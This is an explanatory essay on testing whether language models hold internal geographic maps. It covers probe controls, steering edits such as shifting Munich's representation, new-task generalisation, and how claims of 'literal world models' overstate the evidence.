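Five encodings might explain a good probe score, and separating them takes a sequence of tests that each rule out some of them, because no single experiment can separate them all. The early tests below check whether the score reflects the model, and the later ones require the model to do something new with its positions. No published study appears to have run the tests described as proposals.

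### Controls on decoding

The simplest control is to shuffle the coordinates among the places and refit the probe. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) applied this control to 17 language models of 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Probes recovered the latitude and longitude of held-out cities with an R² of about 0.43 to 0.68, and the scores fell to nearly zero with shuffled labels. The activations therefore carry information about location, but all five encodings would pass this test.

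A second control measures how much a probe can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed the early language model ELMo for parts of speech. They also assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. ELMo could not have represented these tags, so a probe could learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang call predicting these tags a control task, and define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

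A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its slight advantage on the real tags may come from memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the random-tag score to 80.6% and barely changed the real-tag score. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a common way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably increase selectivity.

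Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a control task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The objection has less force for cities, whose positions don't depend on the sentence.

The control does need adapting for another reason. Words recur, so a probe can reuse a tag it has memorised, but each place appears in the data only once. Memorising a random position for Lyon doesn't help a probe predict the one for Turin, so every probe would score about zero on held-out places. Countries do recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem with states taken from different points in a model's written reasoning, where the point alone partly predicted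 the outcome. One of its controls gives all the states from the same point a single random label.

A proposed equivalent for geography is a scrambled atlas. Researchers would shuffle the countries' centres at random, fit one probe to the true centres and another to the shuffled ones, and compare their scores. If the activations held only unrelated country labels, both probes would do equally well. If they held a coordinate map, the probe fitted to the true centres should do much better, because no linear formula can turn a real map into a scrambled one. The test needs at least four countries, since stretching and shearing can move any three points that are not in a line onto any other three. It would not rule out labels for larger regions, such as West Africa, because these also make the true centres easier to learn.

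Testing an untrained network shows how much of a score comes from the input and the researchers' processing. In the taxi study by Vafa and colleagues, a probe of an untrained transformer identified the current intersection only 10% of the time. Researchers have to repeat every step of the analysis on the untrained network, including any averaging of activations, because averaging alone can create spatial structure.

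Static embeddings and a predictor given only the country serve a similar purpose, and the country-only predictor outscored the largest Llama-2 model on the world map. Garg recommends reporting a nested series of baselines when no single one is obviously right. For places, the series could start with spelling, then add the country and the province. A map is still needed to explain only what a probe recovers beyond the last baseline.

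A linear probe for latitude and longitude already reduces each activation to two numbers, but researchers can further limit its size by restricting how many directions in the activations it uses. A flat coordinate map needs two directions and a globe needs three, while unrelated labels for 200 countries can take up 199. A good score from the few strongest principal components would therefore be evidence against unrelated country labels, but not against an encoding derived from word co-occurrence, whose strongest components are long waves across the map. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) counts a probe's complexity as part of its score, so researchers don't have to choose a size limit.

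### Holding out whole regions

Most studies hold out places at random, so the probe has usually been trained on other places in the same region. A probe trained on Lyon and Nantes can place Toulouse fairly well even if the model's representation encodes only that Toulouse is in France. Holding out every place in France removes this shortcut, but the probe could still rely on labels for larger regions or on a layout derived from pairwise facts or connections.

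*CartoVec* (2026), a study of numerical codes for locations, holds out square tiles of territory for testing and notes that this leaves no gap between the training and test areas. A test place near the edge of a tile may therefore be just across the street from a training place. A buffer strip around each held-out tile would prevent this.

A model can pass the test with a whole region held out. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or whether two lines cross. The models received only arbitrary codes for the cities, never their coordinates. Park also placed 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the Atlantic Ocean. When the training data included Atlantis from the start, a probe fitted only on real cities located the Atlantis cities as accurately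 as other held-out cities. But Atlantis lies between continents whose cities were used to fit the probe, so this is easier than locating the Americas with a probe fitted only on cities across the ocean.

A model with a good map can also fail the test, because the probe has to learn how the model's axes relate to latitude and longitude. Within Europe, many directions in the activations may rise towards the east, including some that track language or climate. A probe trained only on European places can't distinguish the directions that continue to rise in Asia. Ridge regression also penalises large weights, which pulls predictions towards the middle of the training places. The probe can therefore place a country outside their range in the right direction but too close to them.

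A probe can miss a representation if it uses the wrong axes, as happened with models trained on the board game Othello. In the results that Garg reanalysed, a linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time. Knowing only which player placed each disc is enough to reach 80%. When researchers probed instead for whether a disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, a linear probe was right 99% of the time.

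For geography, the corresponding mistake may be to treat longitude as a straight line. Chen and colleagues fitted some of their probes to minimise error measured as distance on the globe rather than in degrees, and the plotted cities grouped better into their countries, but their linear probes still computed longitude as a weighted sum. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) tested for a loop directly and found a correlation of 0.93 in one comparison, which it takes as a sign that longitude may be circular in the model.

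Another proposal is to score a held-out region more fairly by sliding, rotating and resizing the predicted layout before comparing it with the real one. This corrects for a wrong conversion to map coordinates but not for a missing layout. A pure region code would still fail, because it puts every place in the region at the same point, and those places would still share one point after the adjustment. Shuffling the places within the region would show how good a fit can arise by chance.

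### Checking the geometry

The tests so far all fit a probe to true coordinates, so the probe may supply geometry that the model lacks. In Park, models trained on a single task had representations with very different shapes when plotted by their strongest principal components. The distance task gave threads, the angle task a two-dimensional sheet and the compass task scattered clusters. A linear probe hid these differences because it recovered the coordinates from most of the models. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the principal components showed the world map without using any coordinate labels.

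That result is hard to explain with unrelated group labels, but it does not rule out a transition graph. A network that memorises links, or blends each word with its neighbours, can produce a grid in the same kind of plot.

Coordinates also make displacements add up. In the hypothetical town, the hospital is 800 metres east and 800 metres north of the church, and the station is 200 metres east and 100 metres south of the hospital, so the station must be 1,000 metres east and 700 metres north of the church. Subtracting activations cannot test this, because (*B* − *A*) + (*C* − *B*) equals *C* − *A* for any three vectors, including random ones. The test must use displacements that the model produces separately for each pair, for instance by answering questions.

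This test, also a proposal, is most informative when the model's answers are wrong. Suppose a model with a coordinate map places the hospital 100 metres too far east. The first displacement is then 100 metres too long and the second 100 metres too short, so the errors cancel and the sum still agrees with the direct answer. If the model instead stores each pair as a separate fact, the errors would not generally cancel. With independent errors of about 50 metres each, the three answers would typically disagree by √3 × 50, or 87 metres. Errors that cancel would therefore count against a constraint encoding made of independent facts. The test is much less useful for a model whose answers are almost perfect, because correct facts are always consistent.

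Distances can also reveal inconsistency, and they work over long ranges on a globe, where compass bearings do not add up in this way. Researchers could ask the model for the distance between every pair of cities and apply the double-centring method from earlier. If the distances are consistent, two eigenvalues should be large for cities in a small region, and three for cities across the whole world, after the researchers convert surface distances to straight-line distances through the Earth. Inconsistent distances would produce many sizeable eigenvalues, some of them negative.

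A further test is whether a probe orders places correctly within a region, and Llama-2-7B passed a version of this test for countries. A useful control is to shuffle the true coordinates among the places in each country, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* did with outcomes among states from the same point. A probe fitted to the shuffled coordinates can learn each country's centre but not the layout inside it. If the probe fitted to the true coordinates orders places within countries no better than the control, the country label is enough to explain its score.

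### Shifting one city

None of these tests shows whether the model uses the positions. Suppose a language model can answer questions about distances in Europe, and we have used a probe to find a direction in its activations that appears to represent north. We add enough of this direction to the activation for Munich to move the probe's reading 5 degrees north, or about 560 kilometres. The new position is still in Germany, between Hamburg and Berlin.

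If the model works out distances from coordinates, all its answers about Munich should change to match. Hamburg should go from about 610 kilometres north to 115 kilometres west-north-west, Prague from 300 kilometres north-east to 395 kilometres south-south-east, and Rome from 700 kilometres south to 1,250. The other encodings predict different answers.

| Encoding | Distances and bearings from Munich | Munich's country |
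|---|---|---|
| Coordinate map | All change together and fit one new position | Germany, then Denmark after a stronger push |
| Group-membership code | Little change at first, then a jump | Germany, then a sudden switch |
| Constraint encoding | Change only for pairs whose stored facts the edit altered | Germany |
| Relative-position encoding | Change only for the current reference, such as a destination | Germany |
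| Transition graph | No distances to change, but the connections may switch to another city's | That of whichever city the model now confuses with Munich |

With a group-membership code, the probe's "north" is a sum of country features weighted by latitude, so pushing Munich along it strengthens the features for Iceland, Finland and Norway the most. Munich may therefore jump to Iceland without passing through Denmark. With a constraint encoding, the answer may also depend on the order of the cities. If the model stores a copy of the distance with each city, it might give a new distance from Munich to Prague but the old one from Prague to Munich.

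To score the result, researchers could ask the model for the distances from Munich to ten other cities and find the single position that best fits them. A position has two coordinates, so eight distances remain to check whether the answers are consistent. Researchers could then test whether the fitted position moves steadily north as the push grows.

The full test has been proposed but not run. Chen and colleagues came closest when they shifted a model's representation of Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, but they checked only which country a classifier predicted. In the taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues moved the taxi only between real intersections, which would also be possible if the model had only a transition graph.

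A failure would be hard to interpret. The model may have memorised that Munich is 610 kilometres from Hamburg and recall this from the names alone, or it may store another copy of Munich's location that the edit does not change. Small towns would work better than famous cities, because the training text is less likely to state the distances between them.

### How edits can mislead

Any large change to an activation can disturb the output, so researchers compare an edit with random ones. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) scales each random direction to match the size of the real edit. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one being tested. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), pushing a model along a learned direction changed the result by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for a perpendicular one.

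Random directions are a weak control because most of them may have little effect on later layers. A stronger control for Munich would be a direction, such as population, that the model clearly responds to but that should not affect location. Shifting Munich's representation east is another good comparison, since it should change the same answers in a different and predictable way.

Edits can also succeed for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that many common methods produce activations unlike any the model computes naturally. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses and that happens to give the expected answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that a measure of how far an edited activation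 lies from natural ones responds to both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

Replacing Munich's whole activation with that of a real town near Hamburg would keep the activation natural. But it would also bring in everything the model has stored about that town, including its region, neighbours and any memorised distances. All five encodings would then predict much the same change. Partial edits distinguish the encodings better, but are also the most likely to produce unnatural activations.

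### Steering along a curve

One response is to find out where the natural activations lie and keep the edit among them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, which formed a loop. They then moved the activation from one day to another in two ways:

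straight line: (1 − *t*) *h*₀ + *t* *h*₁

along the curve: *s*((1 − *t*) *u*₀ + *t* *u*₁)

Here *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the activations for the two days, *u*₀ and *u*₁ are their positions along the curve, and *s* converts a position on the curve back into an activation. As *t* rises from 0 to 1, both paths lead from the first day to the second.

The model's answer passed through the days in order along the curve but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line, which cuts across the inside of the loop. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the model's output probabilities deviated from its usual ones. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, it was on average 2.8 times lower along the curve than along the line.

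In the Munich test, a sudden jump between countries need not mean that the model has a group-membership code. If the model stores the world as a curved surface, a straight push north leaves that surface and could also cause a jump. Gradual, consistent changes would support a coordinate map, but a jump would count against one only if the edit had followed the curve.

Wurgaft and colleagues also used a 5×5 grid of words that the model learned from a random walk in its prompt. They fitted a curved sheet to the activations and could change the row and column of the model's position independently. Editing the activations along a straight line again caused jumps.

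But the fitting procedure partly guarantees the orderly steps. Wurgaft and colleagues used the true layout to fit the sheet, which passes through the average activation for every word. A path along the sheet will therefore pass through the words in between in the right order, even if their activations have no spatial relation to one another. They also report a high correlation (0.99 for the grid) between distances along the surface fitted to activations and distances along the surface fitted to outputs. This result has a similar weakness, because the same layout shaped both surfaces.

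The reverse experiment is less open to this objection. For weekdays, months, letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the outputs change smoothly, without requiring the activations to stay on the fitted curve. The path they found for weekdays matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

A harder proposed test would leave one word out when fitting the sheet. Researchers would then steer the model's activations to the spot where the sheet predicts that word should be and check whether the model continues the walk as if it were at that word. If the words' activations were unrelated, a sheet fitted to the others could not predict the missing one.

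### New tasks

A map should also be useful for tasks that played no part in forming it. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this with nearly the same cities and the same seven tasks as Park. They trained 278 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. They then taught each model to calculate the angle between a line joining two cities and a line joining two others. In each training example for this new task, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from both groups and counted answers within 10 degrees as correct.

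On new questions of the familiar kind, the typical model was right 89% of the time. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. A model can therefore answer new questions about familiar combinations of places without having a frame that extends to unfamiliar ones. A linear probe fitted before the new task partly predicted which models would reach 30%. The 10% of models with the best probe results included 7 of those 15, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

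In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park added each city's true coordinates to the activations, which raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 17%, so the gain came from the geometry and not from marking each city with a distinctive vector.

In the same study, models trained on data that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere formed two separate maps, and none exceeded 20% accuracy on questions that mixed the two groups. Further training on such questions did not join the maps. Training one of these models to reproduce the activations of a model that had seen mixed data from the start raised its accuracy, but training it to reproduce that model's answers hardly helped. A probe fitted on all the cities might place both groups correctly and so fail to reveal that the maps are separate.

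Park reversed the test by adding new cities, rather than a new task, to a trained model. The model had a clear map and could do all seven tasks. Park then trained it on the new cities, in Atlantis, mainly through one type of question and tested it on the others. After training on angle questions, the model could use the new cities in every task, but after training on distance questions, it could use them only for distances. A probe fitted on the original cities also misplaced Atlantis far more when the new training included distances. So a model can have a shared map of the original cities and still fail to add new ones to it.

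### New shortcuts

People and models can find a new route with a transition graph, so finding one is weak evidence of a coordinate map. A better test is to ask how long a shortcut would be if someone built it. Suppose no account of the town mentions a direct path from the market to the mill. If the coordinates place the mill 700 metres east and 1,000 metres north of the market, a straight path would be about 1.2 kilometres long. A transition graph gives only the number of moves along existing streets.

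A graph labelled with lengths and angles could also give the answer by adding up the links of a known route, but its errors would accumulate. If each link has an independent error of 20 metres, a route of four links is typically off by 40 metres and one of sixteen links by 80. With a coordinate map, the error depends only on how well the model has placed the two ends. Another proposed test would therefore distinguish the two by asking about many pairs of places that are the same distance apart but separated by different numbers of links.

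The Manhattan taxi model would be a good test subject because it already represents the bearing to the destination. Researchers could retrain it without any rides between two particular neighbourhoods, while keeping the rides that connect each to the rest of the city. If the model still represented the bearing from one neighbourhood to the other correctly, it could not have memorised that bearing from rides between them and would have to compute it from their locations.

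## How the wording of findings overstates or understates them

Researchers have not yet run the most demanding of these tests, but many already call what they have found a map or a world model. Others deny in equally strong terms that a model has a map.

### From "literal world models" to "basic ingredients"

On 4 October 2023, Wes Gurnee announced the Llama-2 results on X as "a literal map of the world inside the activations of Llama-2!" The blog post *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023) reproduces the announcement and the accompanying abstract. In the abstract, Gurnee and Tegmark ask whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or a coherent model of the process that generates the data, and conclude that they learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models".

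ICLR, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, has two web pages for it with different abstracts. On one, Gurnee and Tegmark still write of "literal world models". On the other, they conclude that "further investigation is needed" and that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They also changed the question, so that the alternative to superficial statistics is now "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world", which is much easier to show than a model of the data-generating process. Both abstracts describe the datasets and findings in the same sentences.

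The milder wording fits the evidence better. It also agrees with the paper's introduction, where Gurnee and Tegmark write that these representations are not "a dynamic causal world model in their own right". But in one version of the full paper, the abstract has the revised, milder ending while the discussion still concludes that predicting the next token is enough for "learning a literal map of the world".

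Other writers then repeated the stronger reading. The philosophy paper *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls the plotted positions "striking visual evidence" and infers that the representations "go beyond mere statistical associations". A plot can't show that, because word counts alone predict much of the geometry, and a predictor given only each place's country gets a higher R² than Llama-2.

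### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted the early abstract in a blog post within days of the announcement. He accepted the results but argued that finding something that correlates with space does not mean it "genuinely represents" space. People mention Dallas and Austin together in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes, so even much older methods can recover some geography from text. Marcus also pointed out that the published plot puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic.

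Ernest Davis, a frequent co-author of Marcus's, suggested a test to him in which the model is asked for the distance between a city that the plot puts in the Atlantic and one that it puts in the right place. If the model works out distances from the plotted positions, its answer should contain the same error. Davis was willing to bet at "very long odds" that it would not. Gurnee and Tegmark had already run into a related problem in preliminary experiments. Their models had trouble answering basic questions about spatial relations without reasoning in several steps, which made it hard to test whether the models used the representations.

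Marcus is right that a correlation is not enough, but every network that learns from data learns from correlations, and it can build a map from them. The Manhattan taxi model was trained only on sequences of tokens, yet editing its encoded position changes its next move as a street graph predicts. This is the best reply to the general objection because it shows that next-token prediction can produce an internal model that the network uses, though it does not show that Llama-2 has one of the whole world.

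The cities plotted in the Atlantic are also weaker evidence than they seem. The dots are the probe's predictions, and a ridge probe pulls uncertain places towards the middle of its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark note that the models do not recognise many of the names in the dataset, so some dots will land far from any plausible position. A map can also be wrong in places and still be a map, as were the seventeenth-century maps that drew California as an island.

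Davis also objected that the model represents longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that the ends meet. Gurnee and Tegmark chose that scale when they trained the probe. Even if the model stored longitude as a loop, a linear probe would still be fitted to a straight scale. Davis is therefore attributing the probe's geometry to the model, much as the phrase "literal map" does. For the same reason, Davis's distance test is more informative if the model gets the distance wrong. An answer that repeated the probe's error would be striking evidence of a map, whereas a correct answer might only mean that the probe's estimate of the city's position was wrong.

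Chen and colleagues presented their experiments on GPT-Neo and DeBERTa as a response to this sort of criticism in *More than Correlation: Do Large Language Models Learn Causal Representations of Space?* But they use "causal" in a different sense from Marcus. They tested whether a representation has causal effects inside the network, whereas he wants a causal model of the world that supports inferences about new situations. A bare label for Japan could have such effects inside the network without containing any geographic information, so even if their experiments had succeeded completely, they would have answered only part of the objection.

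### What a single word can skip

Concluding from a probe score that a model contains a map takes several inferences, and a single word can skip one or more of them. The title *Language Models Represent Space and Time* goes from "decodable" to "represented". Gurnee and Tegmark are more careful in the text, where they allow that space and time may be only "linearly decodable". If decodability were enough for representation, much simpler systems would qualify too. Barenholtz also fitted probes to static word embeddings for other subjects. These probes distinguished sentences about pain from closely matched controls and classified twelve emotions in stories that never named the emotion. We could say that a fixed list of word vectors represents pain, emotion and geography, but then "represents" would no longer distinguish a language model from a table of word statistics.

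Saying that a model uses a spatial representation is a stronger claim than saying it has one. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues write that language models "learn and use an internal model of space". Their edits did affect which country GPT-Neo named, but moving cities towards their true positions hardly helped. These results support only the much weaker claim that edits along the probe's directions can change the model's predictions. Karkada and colleagues likewise write that a model "exploits" the "geometric structure" of its representations, but their comparison of maps of the American states looked only at the shape of the activations.

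In both versions of their abstract, Gurnee and Tegmark describe neurons that "reliably encode spatial and temporal coordinates". The evidence is that a neuron's activity rises or falls with latitude or longitude. Average temperature also follows latitude across European cities, so a neuron that tracked temperature could show the same pattern without being part of a coordinate system. One of the space neurons may track climate, since silencing it mainly disrupted predictions of climate codes. A coordinate system needs several directions with a shared origin, and the model has to combine them to work out distances or bearings. In a passage of their discussion that begins as a conjecture, Gurnee and Tegmark assert that the model "can and does use this coordinate system", but none of their experiments tests whether it combines directions in this way.

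The last step in wording is from calling the representation a graph to calling it a map. Beckmann and colleagues write that the taxi model has a "highly faithful internal map of Manhattan" and argue that it meets the two conditions philosophers set for this kind of representation, correspondence and exploitation. Their argument is reasonable for the street graph but not yet for the city's layout, because they have not shown that the model uses the layout.

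The study they criticise has the same ambiguity. Vafa and colleagues formally define Manhattan as a graph in which every street has a length, but their compression and distinction tests check only which moves are possible. People call some graphs maps. The London Underground map, for example, shows which stations connect but distorts the distances between them, so it would be a poor guide to how long a new tunnel should be. A claim about a "map" therefore needs to specify whether the map represents distances or only connections.

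### Names that assume the answer

AI researchers worried about suggestive names long before language models. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised programmers who named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". According to a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a researcher who does this is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the program's main loop "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

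The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later listed these "wishful mnemonics" among the common fallacies about AI. The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) gives the example of a program that extracts information from texts. It is natural to call this "reading" and then assume the program does something close to what human readers do.

If Gurnee and Tegmark had followed McDermott's advice and named their finding G0034, they would have reported that a weighted sum of activations predicts latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.91. The obvious next question would be whether the model uses G0034, for example to calculate distances. The word "map" makes that question seem already answered. Unlike McDermott's programmers, who were naming code they had written, interpretability researchers name something they have found, so their name is a hypothesis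 they can test.

Claims that a system has a "world model" are harder to test because people use the term for different things. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, calls it a buzzword without an agreed definition, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also notes that it lacks a precise one. Some of the definitions Mitchell collects require an internal simulation, and others require a representation that preserves as much causal structure as the task needs. In reinforcement learning, a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The taxi model's transition graph meets this definition even if it contains no distances. A perfect atlas does not meet it, because an atlas does not predict the result of any action.

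Mitchell also describes a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. The weakest is a lookup table, which contains only memorised answers. The next is a map, such as one of the solar system, which shows which planet is closest to the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows both. Only a simulator can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell puts the findings about place names at the level of maps, along with static word embeddings.

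A map ranks low on this scale because it only has to be something a user can consult. Mitchell points out that the user also needs skills, and asks what acts as the user inside a brain or a network. In a probing study, the researcher is the user. A coordinate map in the stronger sense needs a user inside the model, which would be a later layer that uses the positions to compute a distance or a direction.

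Even a representation that a model uses may be less orderly than its name suggests. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) discusses a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Mitchell was unimpressed when researchers recovered the board with nonlinear probes, because the probes might have computed the board themselves. She found later results with linear probes more persuasive, and she and some collaborators tried to refute them and failed. Editing the encoded board also changed the moves the network predicted as legal, as expected. But a group of students then found evidence that the network tracks the board with many local rules, which they called a "bag of heuristics". One neuron, for example, seemed to implement a rule for updating three squares after a move to A4 when two of them were occupied. Such a collection can be accurate on an ordinary board but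 useless on a larger one, so "learned the rules of Othello" would be an overstatement.

### Overstated verdicts of failure

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the taxi models' "underlying world models are incoherent" and that each model's "implicit street map" bears little resemblance to the real one. "Underlying" and "implicit" suggest something inside the network, but the researchers drew the map from routes the models generated. Their conclusion is accurate for those routes but overstates the incoherence of the random-walk model's internals, because losing track of the taxi's position can produce the same impossible streets.

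MIT's news story went further in its headline, which said that generative AI "doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world". The story's main examples were transformers trained only on taxi routes or games of Othello. Failures in these transformers are a good reason to test larger language models, but they do not show what the larger models understand.

Barenholtz's title, *World Properties without World Models*, can also wrongly suggest that language models contain none of the order that a map would provide. According to the abstract, most of their advantage over static vectors comes from getting the country right, and little comes from this finer order. But after removing the country information, Barenholtz still found some of the finer order in Llama-2-7B with a new probe.

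Good performance can be just as misleading as poor performance. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table. It never makes a mistake, but they see no point in saying it has a model of the game.

### A definition of "world model"

Li and colleagues therefore define a world model by what is inside the network. In the hypothetical town, let *w* be the true state of affairs, such as the walker standing at the church. A written account α(*w*) describes the walk that led there, and the network's early layers, *f*₁, turn the account into activations. A probe *g* then reads a position from the activations. Meanwhile, a surveyor's rule φ assigns the church its coordinates, (0, 1). The activations contain a world model if the two routes from the world to the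 coordinates agree:

*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

The agreement only has to be approximate, but *g* and φ both have to be simple. Otherwise, a powerful enough probe could find a "model" of almost anything. Meeting these conditions is still little more than getting a good probe score, so Li and colleagues add several terms with their own conditions.

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function recovers the world model from the network's input |
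| Emergent | No equally simple function recovers it from the network's output |
| Causal | It determines some aspect of the output, which researchers can check by editing it |
| Local | It works only in a limited range of situations |

These terms make some disputes easier to state. The taxi model's representation of the legal moves is causal but not emergent, since anyone can read the legal moves from its output probabilities. Its representation of the current intersection is a better candidate for an emergent world model, because many intersections allow the same moves, so the legal moves alone don't identify the intersection.

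"Learned" is harder to judge. Li and colleagues say that Gurnee and Tegmark's result needs more work before it can be called learned, because word co-occurrence already contains a rough linear model of geography. But the condition for using the term concerns the network's input, and Llama-2's input is a place name, not a table of co-occurrences. The spelling of names predicts coordinates much worse than the activations do, so on a literal reading the result may already count as learned. The answer depends on whether the statistics of the training text count as part of the input.

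The condition can also exclude representations that a model needs. On the square grid, a walker's east–west position is the number of steps right minus the number of steps left, which is a linear function of the input. The position code in the grid-walker models would therefore not count as learned, even though the one-layer models depend on it to predict the next move.

The definition also doesn't specify which encoding a model has. Any set of numbers that describes the world counts, so a list of country labels would be a world model of countries. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of actions, so the definition doesn't cover where each street leads, which is the part of the taxi model's map that researchers have tested most thoroughly.

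### Several capacities in place of one

Beckmann and colleagues propose studying a network's "world modeling", which they describe as something a system does, instead of asking whether the network *has* a world model. They measure separately whether a model represents the intersections and streets, keeps track of its position, identifies legal moves and heads for its goal. A model can do well on some of these and badly on others. The shortest-path models, for example, have a usable compass but a poor map, and a yes-or-no answer would hide one of those facts.

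Measuring each capacity separately also helps to explain errors. If a model sends a taxi through an impossible turn, it may have the wrong streets, the wrong position or the wrong rule for choosing among moves. The definition by Li and colleagues does not distinguish these failures, because it covers one representation at a time. But its conditions can be applied to each capacity in turn, so the two proposals can be used together.

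The newer proposal also has weaknesses. Beckmann and colleagues recommend their decoding score as an indicator for other tasks, particularly when researchers have also shown that the model uses the decoded information. Using the score without that check would again mean inferring representation from decodability. Their measures also require knowing every intersection and every legal move. Beckmann and colleagues leave open which further capacities a model would need in a world without a fixed list of states, such as the one described in Llama-2's training text. Even with the new term, they still use "map" for both the street graph and the city's layout.

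A precise claim would name the encoding and the task on which researchers tested it. The table gives the strongest wording that each kind of evidence supports.

| Evidence | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| A probe predicts the coordinates of held-out places | "Location is decodable from the activations" |
| The probe also clearly beats spelling, static vectors and region labels | "The model encodes location in more detail than these baselines" |
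| Distances between activations match distances on the ground, without a fitted probe | "The activations have a map-like layout" |
| Edits change the answers to one kind of question as predicted, and control edits do not | "The model uses this information for this task" |
| Edits to position and moves lead to the correct neighbouring places | "The model uses a transition graph" |
| Shifting one place changes all its distances and bearings consistently, even at an unfamiliar spot | "The model uses a coordinate map" |
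| The model's routes require streets that do not exist | "The model's routes do not fit the real street map" |
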